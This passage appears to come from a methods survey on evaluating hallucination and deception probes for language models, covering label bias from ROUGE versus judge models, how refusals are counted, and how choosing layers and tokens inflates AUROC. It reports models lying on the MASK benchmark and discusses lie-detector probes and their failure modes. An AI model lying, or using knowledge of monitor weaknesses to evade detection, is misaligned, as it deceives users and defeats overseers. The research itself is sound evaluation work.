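The assumption of independence fails when the labeller and the probe respond to the same feature of the text. Length is the best-studied example, because a common labelling method penalises long answers.

ROUGE-L, originally a measure for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that a reply and a reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the reply, and recall divides it by the number of words in the reference. The F1 score combines them:

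F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers often label an answer correct if its F1 score exceeds 0.3. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It names the author and says the book came out in 1813, while the reference answer is just "1813". The 12-word reply has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/12, so its F1 score is 0.15 and the correct answer is labelled a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any reply of six or more words fails this test. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes, with a score of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

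An invented example shows how labelling errors that depend on answer length can inflate a detector's AUROC. There are 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and half of each group is long and half short. A detector that scores long answers higher than short ones has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the labeller marks all 30 long correct answers as wrong, the labelled errors consist of 50 long and 20 short answers, while the 30 answers labelled correct are all short. Long answers always outscore short ones, and ties between short answers count as half, so the observed AUROC is 50/70 + 0.5 × 20/70, or 0.86. If the labelling errors were independent of length, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

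In the derivation's row for two truly negative replies, the mislabelled reply no longer has a 0.5 chance of scoring higher, because it is always long and long replies tend to score higher. The observed score can also fall below the true one if the labeller favours long answers and the detector flags them.

Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect in question answering, using seven ways of judging correctness, four models, four datasets and eight methods of estimating a model's uncertainty. Answer length alone was competitive with these methods when correctness was judged by word overlap or by similarity of embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), but it ranked last when judge models were used.

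### ROUGE against a judge model

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how much the labelling method matters for hallucination detectors. In the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Each answer received one label from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and another from GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answer's meaning with that of the reference.

The detectors are unsupervised, so they never see a label. Perplexity rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens of its own answer. For semantic entropy, the model answers the same question ten times, and the score measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. EigenScore measures how much the activations vary between such repeated answers. The last one, eRank, estimates how many dimensions the activations of a single answer occupy:

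eRank = exp(−Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ)

where *p*ₖ is the share of the activations' total variation that lies along the *k*-th direction. These are the AUROCs for Llama on NQ-Open, with the plain length of the answer added for comparison.

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 |
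| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 |

Switching from ROUGE labels to judge labels moves eRank from first to last among the four real detectors, and semantic entropy from third to first. Length drops from first to last in the whole table. Independent errors in either set of labels could not have caused this reversal, because they would shrink every score by the same factor and keep the order.

eRank's dependence on answer length helps explain its fall. An answer of *n* tokens has only *n* activations at a layer, which span at most *n* dimensions, so a short answer necessarily gets a low eRank. On Llama, eRank's correlation with length was 0.76, compared with 0.44 for semantic entropy. But length doesn't explain everything, since perplexity correlated with it even more strongly (0.84) and perplexity's AUROC on NQ-Open hardly changed.

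The largest drop was for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%. ROUGE marked only 7.8% of these answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct, so the judge accepted at least a third of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong.

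Some scores rose under the judge: on TriviaQA with Llama, semantic entropy went from 0.769 to 0.832 and perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. The formula predicts such increases when ROUGE's mistakes are mostly unrelated to the detector's score. ROUGE can therefore make one detector look too good and another too bad on the same answers.

ROUGE and the judge disagreed less when the prompt included five examples of short answers. With no examples, Llama's eRank averaged 0.765 with ROUGE and 0.638 with the judge across the three question sets. With five examples, it averaged 0.707 and 0.678. For EigenScore on Mistral, the gap shrank from 0.161 to 0.066. Shorter answers look more like the references, so ROUGE makes fewer mistakes that depend on length.

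The examples also changed the models' replies. On NQ-Open, Llama declined to answer 139 of 3,610 questions without examples and 692 with them, and the judge's estimate of its accuracy fell from 43.2% to 29.2%. The comparison therefore reflects both better labelling and different replies.

The experiment assumes that the judge is closer to the truth than ROUGE. To support this, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. The judge's agreement with them was 0.723 and ROUGE's was 0.142. But the 200 answers were chosen to represent conflicts between the two labels, so these figures show which label to trust when the two differ and greatly exaggerate how often ROUGE fails on ordinary answers. The sample must also have contained some answers on which the labels agreed, because both had a recall of 0.957, and two labels that always conflict cannot both find nearly all the members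 of a class. Santilli and colleagues provide better evidence about ordinary answers because they drew their 450 questions at random. They collected four human judgements of each answer and also found that judge models agreed with people more closely than the usual overlap measures did.

### What carries over to trained probes

The same mechanism applies to trained probes, though the exact numbers don't, since a trained probe is a different kind of detector. Biased labels raise an unsupervised detector's measured performance only if its scores happen to correlate with response length. Training on biased labels can also teach a probe to score responses by length, which raises its measured performance when the test labels have the same bias.

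Santilli and colleagues compared eight methods, including logistic probes trained on the activation at the last token of the answer. How the probes ranked against perplexity and sequence probability varied greatly with the measure of correctness. Testing a probe with a different measure from the one used to train it can reveal some of this dependence.

A simpler precaution is to compute the AUROC of length alone with the same labels. In the Llama table, a probe with an AUROC of 0.82 under ROUGE labels would have done no better than counting tokens. A high AUROC for length doesn't prove that the labels are biased, because length contains some information about correctness. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels. Testing the probe on correct and wrong answers of similar length would show whether it detects anything besides length.

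### Errors that judge models make

Judge models avoid ROUGE's worst mistakes but make others. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic pipeline's 86.4% of the time. If the manual labels are right and the errors are random and equally common in both labelled classes, *a* and *b* are both 0.136, and a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.79. This estimate is rough because the errors may well cluster in certain scenarios.

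*MAM-AI* (2026), an evaluation of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, shows that a judge suited to one task can fail at another. The model gpt-oss-120b, which had served as the judge for scoring answers against a rubric, failed the validation checks for detecting hallucinations because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Lynx-70B, a model built for hallucination detection, missed few hallucinations but had a precision of 0.36 to 0.57, so *a*, the share of flagged answers that were not hallucinations, was between 43% and 64%. Even if the judge missed no hallucinations and its errors were independent, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score between 0.64 and 0.73 on such labels.

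*MAM-AI* used GPT-5 to categorise every answer that Lynx had flagged. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. This corrects Lynx's false alarms but doesn't catch the hallucinations Lynx missed, because GPT-5 read only the flagged answers.

A judge can also share a bias with the probe, just as ROUGE can. Santilli and colleagues suggest vocabulary and writing style as possible sources of shared bias. If a judge tends to mark hesitant answers as wrong and the probe detects hesitation, the probe's measured performance will be too high. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the detector, since both may then make the same mistakes. Researchers can detect these problems by hand-labelling a sample and checking whether the judge's errors are related to the probe's scores, as well as counting the errors.

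### What to do with refusals

A reply such as "I don't know" makes no false claim but doesn't match the reference answer, so researchers have to choose how to count it, even with a perfect judge.

Suppose a model responds to 100 questions with 50 correct answers, 30 wrong answers and 20 refusals. A probe gives each response an error score. It scores a wrong answer above a correct one 70% of the time, and it gives all the refusals the lowest scores.

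If refusals count as errors, there are 50 positives and 50 negatives, which make 2,500 pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in 1,050 of the 1,500 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. The refusal scores lower in all 1,000 pairs of a refusal and a correct answer. The AUROC is therefore 1,050/2,500, or 0.42.

If refusals count as acceptable replies, there are 30 positives and 70 negatives, which make 2,100 pairs. The same 1,050 successes remain, and all 600 pairs of a wrong answer and a refusal are now successes too, so the AUROC is 1,650/2,100, or 0.79. Both calculations use the same probe and the same replies.

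Published studies treat refusals in three ways. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, a method for detecting hallucinations in models that the detector was not trained on, put explicit abstentions in the same class as correct answers. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 17 datasets, have a judge label each reply as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and then exclude the abstentions. *CHORD* and *OpenHalDet* differ on this point even though several researchers worked on both.

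| Treatment of refusals | Positives | Negatives | AUROC in the example | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as errors | 50 | 50 | 0.42 | *The Illusion of Progress* |
| Left out | 30 | 50 | 0.70 | Li and colleagues |
| Counted with correct answers | 30 | 70 | 0.79 | Deng and colleagues |

Counting refusals as errors can also inflate a probe's AUROC. If the probe in the example had ranked refusals at the top, its AUROC under that convention would have been 0.82. Training is likely to produce such a ranking, since refusals tend to use a few stock phrases and are easy to recognise. On NQ-Open with five examples in the prompt, refusals made up about 27% of the Llama answers that counted as hallucinations. A probe that detected those refusals and scored all other answers at random would have an AUROC of about 0.64.

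The same choice affects how honest a model appears. Ren and colleagues record evasive replies separately from lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the MASK examples, which gives it an honesty score of 73.4%. No model in their comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time, so at least 27 points of Claude's score come from examples in which it was evasive or had no consistent belief.

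The right label for a refusal sometimes depends on the question. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) includes questions about things that do not exist, for which an admission of ignorance is the correct answer. For ordinary questions, the label depends on what the monitor should catch. Someone who wants to stop false claims from reaching users has no reason to flag a refusal, while someone looking for a model that conceals what it knows may want to flag one. Leaving refusals out gives the clearest measure of whether a probe separates wrong answers from correct ones, but it doesn't show how the probe will score refusals in use. Reporting the number of refusals and the AUROC under each convention would let readers compare the result with other studies.

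## Which layer and token positions are read

Researchers must choose which of the thousands of activations from a labelled reply to probe. They usually fix the token position in advance, train a separate probe at each layer, plot the scores against depth and report the highest one. The token position limits the information available to the probe. The layer can affect which property the probe detects. Reporting the highest score makes the result look better than it is.

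### What a curve of scores by layer shows

Each point on a layer curve comes from a different probe, trained and tested at that layer. The curve shows how well a linear probe can separate the classes at each layer, but not whether the probes rely on the same information. Probes at layers 5 and 20 could both score 0.99 even if one responds to a word in the prompt and the other to a property the model has computed from the whole text.

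One way to check whether probes at two layers read the same signal is to compute the cosine similarity between their directions. All layers write to the same residual stream, so a high cosine suggests that the signal is the same. A low cosine is harder to interpret, because a model may move information from one direction to another between layers. Testing each layer's probe on a new dataset and seeing where it fails is usually more informative.

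The shape of the curve also depends on how hard the dataset is. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tests bias probes on two older language models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On an easy dataset, the AUROC was close to 1 at every layer, so the curve had no peak to interpret. On a harder one, the last layer was never the best, and the best was often layer 1 or 2. According to the paper, this is because the evidence of bias lay in particular words, and early layers contain the most information about individual words. An early peak can therefore mean that particular words are enough to predict the label.

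### Anticipating an answer and recognising one

A probe that works at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, supports the claim that the activations anticipate the answer. A good score at the last response token shows only that the activations reflect whether a finished answer is right, because they can draw on the whole reply. A good score at the token in the reply where the model commits to an answer also supports the claim that the activations reflect whether that answer is right, but there they cannot draw on the text that follows.

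Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, drew attention to this last position. They defined exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct. In a reply that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and goes on to describe the city, these are the tokens of "Hartford". A second language model located them automatically. Probes then predicted whether each answer was correct, with these AUROCs on trivia and mathematics questions:

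| Token read | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Last response token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Orgad and colleagues used validation data to choose the layer separately for each token, so the exact answer token's advantage was not just the result of a shared layer that happened to suit it. The signal was strong just after the prompt, faded as the model wrote, peaked at the answer and rose again towards the end of the reply. A probe on the last token can therefore miss information that was easy to read a few words earlier. But probing the exact answer token requires a reply with an identifiable answer, and there is none when, for example, a shop assistant deceives a customer by not mentioning a product recall.

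The scores at the last prompt token also depend on how the model generated its replies. Orgad and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, so each question had only one reply. With repeated sampling, a probe at that token could not have distinguished right from wrong replies to the same question.

A probe can also succeed at the last prompt token by reading something about the question, such as whether a name is familiar, rather than whether the model will answer correctly. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish language models on famous, obscure and invented people and places. Before the models began to answer, linear probes separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Yet under a strict judge, the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest for 19. It was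 much harder to predict which answers about famous athletes would be correct. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the largest model, but the results were inconsistent across models and definitions of a correct answer.

A second model can help separate a model's decision about how to reply from its reading of the prompt. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave 100 requests with a mildly awkward premise to Llama 3.3 70B, which asked for clarification on 42 and gave a substantive answer to the other 58. A probe at the last prompt token predicted which it would do with a balanced accuracy of 0.866 (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, with 0.5 as chance). The same kind of probe, trained on a 1-billion-parameter model that had read the prompts but written none of the replies, reached 0.72, presumably because some prompts were visibly more ambiguous than others.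 Only the remaining gap of almost 0.15 could reflect a decision specific to the larger model, and part of that gap may come from its more detailed reading of the prompt.

The study's stronger evidence for anticipation comes from an intervention. Jalal-Kamali took the difference between the two classes' average activations at the last prompt token and added it to the residual stream at different positive and negative strengths while the model wrote. On 50 test prompts, the share of clarifying questions was 0% at the most negative strength, 40% without the intervention, and 86% at the most positive strength.

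A probe on the answer may rely on information from the question, because attention can carry that information forward. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) examines this in 12 language models by blocking attention to the key words of the question and observing how the probe's predictions change. It distinguishes between a signal that depends on information from the question and one that comes from the generated answer itself. The token position therefore limits the information available to a probe, but an intervention is needed to find out which information the probe uses.

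The names of token positions can also mislead. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. But each prompt contained a medical question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct, so their probe tested recognition of a correct answer.

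### A truth probe at every layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show how much can change with depth while the usual test score stays the same. They studied Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B on nine sets of true and false statements:

| Task | What the model has to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
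| F1 | One negated fact | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly two of Paris and Marseille are in France |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Two of six listed cities are in Germany and one is in Greece |
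| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Poulis and colleagues used sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements, with half the statements in each set true. They trained a logistic probe at every layer on 70% of each set and tested it on the rest. Each probe read the activation at the final token, which was a full stop when the statement stood alone.

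On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect by the early or middle layers. Probes for arithmetic and the longer counts improved much later. F3 resembles the simple facts more than it does the other counting tasks, probably because the model can check whether both cities are in the country without counting.

The F0 probes were near perfect on F0 from layer 4 onwards, so a researcher who tested them only on F0 could have picked almost any layer after that. But when Poulis and colleagues used the same probes to score the negated facts in F1, the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning that the probes ranked nearly every false negation above nearly every true one. The probes began to rank negated facts correctly in the middle layers.

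A probe that detected only the word "not" could not produce this result. Its AUROC would be 0.5 on both sets, because every statement in F1 contains the word and none in F0 does. A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would fit the result much better. It would be right about every simple fact and wrong about every negated one, because "Paris" and "France" match in a true simple statement, while "Paris" and "Australia" do not match in a true negation.

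### Why layer 12 suggested two dimensions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had explained failures on negated statements with two directions. The polarity-invariant direction *t*_G separates true from false whether or not the statement is negated. The polarity-dependent direction *t*_P also separates them, but the order reverses under negation. Let *τ* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of an activation that depends on truth is then roughly

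*τ* *t*_G + *τp* *t*_P

For affirmative statements this equals *τ*(*t*_G + *t*_P), so a probe trained only on them learns something like *w* = *t*_G + *t*_P. For negated statements it equals *τ*(*t*_G − *t*_P). If the two directions are at right angles, the average score of true statements minus that of false ones is

affirmative: 2(|*t*_G|² + |*t*_P|²)

negated: 2(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²)

The negated difference is negative whenever *t*_P is the longer of the two, and the probe then ranks negated statements backwards.

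Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 for *t*_P and 0.10 for *t*_G. If we use these shares as the squared lengths, the difference on negated statements is (0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38), or −0.58 times the difference on affirmative ones. A trained probe won't follow this simplified model exactly, but it explains why the scores reverse instead of falling to chance.

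At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, both shares were about 0.33, so describing that layer accurately does require two directions of similar importance. By layer 16, *t*_G explained more and *t*_P explained less and less. Someone who studied only layer 7 might have concluded that the model has no general representation of truth, and someone who started at a later layer might have missed the polarity-dependent direction.

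Earlier work chose the layer with the highest ratio of variance between true and false statements to variance within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so it does not identify one correct layer. They interpret the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. Bürger and colleagues had also found this structure in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models, and for statements in German. Both accounts could be right if many models pass through a similar stage, but Poulis and colleagues report the variance shares only for Llama 3.1 8B.

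### What an instruction to assess truth changes

Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the cue "Answer:" after it. On F0 to F2, the directions learned with and without this added text were almost orthogonal. Probes trained on the plain statements were less accurate at some layers when tested on statements with the added text, and the loss was consistently large on F3 to F5. Directions learned with different wordings of the question were very similar to each other.

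The instruction changes the final token from a full stop to a colon, adds words to the prompt and asks for a judgement. Five templates help separate the effects of these changes.

| Text before the statement | Text after it | Direction compared with the plain statement's | Transfer to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about correctness | "Answer:" | Very different | Better from arithmetic to simple facts |
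| Question about correctness | "Answer." | Very different | Not reported |
| Question about correctness | Nothing | Similar | Not reported |
| Four unrelated words | "Answer:" | Different, but less so | Much as without an instruction |
| Request to read the sentence | "Answer:" | Different, but less so | Much as without an instruction |

Replacing the colon with a full stop made almost no difference, so the punctuation was not responsible. The question about correctness had little effect without the answer cue. The cue plausibly matters because the model has to predict a verdict at the final token after "Answer:", whereas in a plain statement that token ends a sentence. The two unrelated prefixes also moved the direction, so a changed direction alone does not show that the model has assessed the statement.

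Transfer between tasks is better evidence that the truth question has an effect. At layer 25, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2 without an instruction and 1.0 with one. A probe trained on two operations transferred weakly without an instruction and reached 0.96 with one. Prefixes that did not ask for an assessment brought no such improvement. In the Gemma models, by contrast, the gain appeared mainly in probes trained on counting.

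No template made the probes work well on the harder tasks. On plain statements, a probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, whereas one trained on F4 itself scored 0.82. Performance fell as soon as the list grew from two cities to three. Poulis and colleagues attribute this drop to task difficulty, but longer lists also make the statements longer. They did not check whether the models could answer the counting questions. If a model cannot count the cities, its activations may not encode whether the statement is true. The probes also read only the final token, so the information could have been present at other tokens.

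### How picking the best layer inflates a score

Even a probe that has learned nothing will rarely score exactly 0.5 on a finite test set. With *n*₁ positive and *n*₂ negative examples, the standard error of a chance AUROC is

SE = √[(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₂)]

For 100 examples per class this gives √(201 / 120,000), or 0.041. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean. A researcher who tested 32 independent layers and reported the best one would therefore get about 0.585 with no signal at all. The same calculation gives these average best scores for other sizes:

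| Test examples per class | Standard error | Best of 16 layers | Best of 32 layers | Best of 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.57 | 0.585 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Layers in a real model are correlated, because each one adds to the residual stream but leaves most of it unchanged. If the chance errors of every pair of layers have correlation *r*, the best layer's average excess over 0.5 is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.9, the best of 32 layers would average 0.527, instead of 0.585 if the layers were independent.

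Reporting the best layer's score can also bias comparisons between models, since deeper models have more layers to choose from. In preliminary runs, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) took the best score from every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. The researchers then probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model and chose the layer on separate data. For each task, the highest score exceeded the chosen layer's score by only 0.001 to 0.019 on average, and the gap did not generally grow with depth. The paper's trends with model size therefore did not come from this bias.

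### The medical study under different layer rules

Mishra and colleagues report results with shuffled labels and for several ways of choosing the layer. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, and paired each with a correct and a wrong answer. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinical note and colloquial language. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100, which gave 100 examples per class in each style. They probed every second layer of four models and, for each model and style, reported the layer that scored best on the test data.

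To check for false signals, the researchers shuffled the training labels and retrained the probes. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, about what chance would give. But the main results used the best layer, so they should be compared with the shuffled probes' best-layer scores. Those averaged 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and style and reached 0.622 in one of them. The 0.622 is extreme even for a best-layer score, since it is the highest of 16 such scores, each the highest of 13 to 17 layers.

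On textbook prose, probes scored between 0.733 and 0.802 with real labels and between 0.509 and 0.562 with shuffled ones, so the signal is clear. The margin is much smaller on clinical notes, where Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.623 with real labels and 0.592 with shuffled ones. This comparison is rough because Mishra and colleagues report real-label scores of 0.71 to 0.77 for the shuffling test, well above their main clinical-note average of 0.631, so the two sets of scores may come from different test sets.

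The layer rule also affects what the study says about writing style. These are the average drops in AUROC from textbook prose to the other three styles:

| How the layer was chosen | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each model and style | 0.095 |
| One layer per model, best on average over all four styles | 0.080 |
| One layer per model, best on textbook prose | 0.160 |

Only the last rule matches a monitor whose developers have seen only textbook prose. Mishra and colleagues also used this rule when they applied the probe to other exam datasets. The AUROC fell by 0.21 on MedMCQA and by 0.12 on the medical part of MMLU.

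They conclude that the probe is largely robust to writing style but fails under some changes of dataset, with the MedMCQA drop about twice the style drop. That comparison uses a fixed layer for MedMCQA (a drop of 0.21) but the most favourable layer for each style (a drop of 0.095). At the same fixed layer, the style drop is 0.160, so the MedMCQA drop is only about 1.3 times as large, and the MMLU drop of 0.12 is smaller than the style drop instead of larger. MedMCQA is still the hardest change, but these results do not support the general claim that style matters less than the dataset.

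*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports a larger reversal, though in models of electrical brain recordings, not language. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer beat the output when the researchers chose it on test data but did worse when they chose it on validation data.

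### Choosing the layer without using the test data

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on separate data and use the test set once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks one of 32 layers by cross-validation within the training set. It splits the training data into five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been scored. It then tests the layer with the highest average score on evaluation sets that played no part in the choice.

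When there are too few examples for a separate test set, nested cross-validation allows every example to serve as test data without influencing the choice of layer for its own test:

1. Divide the data into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. Within the other four, run a smaller cross-validation for every layer and pick the best one.
3. Train a probe at that layer on all four parts and score the part set aside.
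4. Repeat with each outer part in turn and average the five scores.

The chosen layer may differ between rounds, so the average describes the whole procedure, not one layer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) uses nested cross-validation, with five outer and three inner folds, to check a method that combines several layers. The earlier scores were too high by at most 0.010, so the bias can be negligible when the signal is strong and the data are plentiful.

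Choosing a layer on separate data prevents selection bias, but the chosen layer may still fail on other data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the usual validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two probes. The researchers considered these layers unusually early and used role-play data to select layers 22 and 36 instead. For the second probe, moving from layer 5 to layer 36 raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.956 on one test but lowered it from 0.292 to 0.000 on another. Validation data that resemble the training data can lead to choosing a layer where the probe detects only a superficial difference. Similarly, F0 alone was not enough to reveal the problem in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

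The other remedy still selects the best layer but measures how high that selection can push a score by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the analysis at every layer, records the best score and does this many times. The best score with the real labels then has to exceed nearly all of the shuffled best scores. Brzezinka used this test with 42 examples per class and found that 5% of the shuffled analyses had a best AUROC above about 0.70 to 0.74. An AUROC of 0.70 would therefore have been weak evidence, but the probes for famous and invented names scored far higher. When the layer was chosen on separate data, the unsupervised measures and the probes in that comparison still scored 0.93 to 0.99.

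### A nested design that left out the layer

Jalal-Kamali combined nested cross-validation with shuffled labels, but neither accounted for the choice of layer. The probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so the penalty on large weights mattered a lot. The inner loop chose the strength of that penalty, and the outer loop tested the result on held-out examples. This procedure ran separately at every fourth layer of the 80-layer model. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The highest of the 20 scores was 0.866.

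For each layer, Jalal-Kamali also shuffled the labels 200 times and reran the procedure. If *b* of *m* shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, which is correct for one layer chosen in advance. For the best of 20 layers, the simplest correction multiplies this by 20, giving 0.10, so no result can be significant at the usual 0.05 level. Applying each shuffle to all 20 layers and keeping the highest score would test the peak directly, without the multiplication by 20.

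The omission probably makes little difference here. With classes of 42 and 58 examples, balanced accuracy at chance has a standard error of about 0.05, and the best of 20 independent layers would average about 0.60. The real scores beat all 200 shuffles at every probed layer from 16 onwards, which is hard to explain by one lucky choice of layer. Picking the peak also has a limited effect because scores plateau from layer 36 to 76, where the other probed layers score at most 0.04 lower. For the steering experiment, Jalal-Kamali used layer 40, which lies on this plateau and leaves half the network to process the change.

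## What form the probe takes

After choosing the examples, labels, layer and tokens, researchers choose the function that turns activations into a score. This function has a scoring rule for a single activation and, if the probe reads several tokens, a pooling rule that combines them. A flexible scoring rule can find information that a simple one misses, but it can also learn the labels while relying little on the model's own processing. The pooling rule determines how much a few informative tokens affect the score of a long text.

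### What four kinds of probe can fit

Difference-of-means and logistic probes are both linear, but they can perform very differently. Suppose activations have two entries, and both average 2 points higher for deceptive replies than for honest ones. Within each class, the entries are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 100. The difference of means is (2, 2), which weights both entries equally, so noise from the second entry dominates the score and the AUROC is 0.61. The best linear weighting divides each difference by its variance, which gives (2, 0.02) and an AUROC of 0.92. Logistic training can approach this weighting with enough examples.

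It often doesn't. A linear classifier with *D* inputs and a constant can separate any labelling of up to *D* + 1 points, barring accidental alignments. Activations in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 entries, so a logistic probe can fit 400 training replies perfectly even if their labels are random. Many directions fit equally well, and regularisation influences which one the probe learns. The usual method adds a penalty λ|*w*|² to the loss. At the minimum,

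2λ*w* = average of (*y* − *p*)*h*

A strong penalty keeps *w* close to zero. With balanced classes, every *p* then stays near 0.5, and the right-hand side becomes a quarter of the difference between the class means. A heavily penalised logistic probe is therefore a difference-of-means probe with a different scale. Tuning λ on validation data, as Kumar did with four settings, selects a probe between this one and an unpenalised logistic probe.

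A multilayer probe (MLP) passes the activation through one or more layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, so it can detect combinations. Suppose one entry is positive when a statement is true and another is positive when the prompt asks for honesty. A reply disobeys the prompt when exactly one of them is positive. No single weighted sum can separate these replies from the rest, but a small multilayer probe can. It also has far more weights to fit. Kumar's probe had 256 hidden units, so on the largest model its first layer had about 1.4 million weights, trained on 1,200 replies.

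An attention probe learns two directions. One scores each token and the other decides how much that token counts.

| Probe | What it can fit | What a high held-out score supports | What a low score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | A shift between class averages | The averages differ along a usable direction | Another direction may separate the classes |
| Logistic | Any flat boundary | One direction separates these classes | The boundary may be curved, or the examples too few |
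| Multilayer | Curved boundaries and combinations | The activation contains the information, though the probe may do some of the work | The examples may be too few, or the information may lie at other tokens |
| Attention | A weighted choice among tokens | Some of the tokens contain the information | The weighting may fail on longer texts |

Training two forms of probe on the same data can help explain a low score. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear and multilayer probes on small models trained in different ways. In one transformer, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the multilayer probe 0.969. In another, they scored 0.560 and 0.525. The linear probe's low score in the second transformer was therefore not due to a curved boundary, or at least not one that a probe with a single hidden layer could learn.

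### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, set out to measure how much a probe learns by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gives every distinct word one random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. The language model has no reason to represent such tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which tag. They define

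selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, and found that popular probes were not selective. Linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar tagging accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to regularise multilayer probes, but it did not make them more selective, while other methods did. Accuracy alone slightly favoured ELMo's first layer, but the second was substantially more selective, so it was unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

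A control task gives each word a fixed random tag, so a probe can score well by memorising the tags of words that return in the test data. Shuffling labels among examples instead leaves nothing to carry over, so even a very flexible probe should score at chance. The shuffled controls in *Refit the Probe* averaged between 0.498 and 0.502 on a task where chance is 0.5. Such a control can expose a leak between training and test data, but it is little use for measuring how much the probe can memorise.

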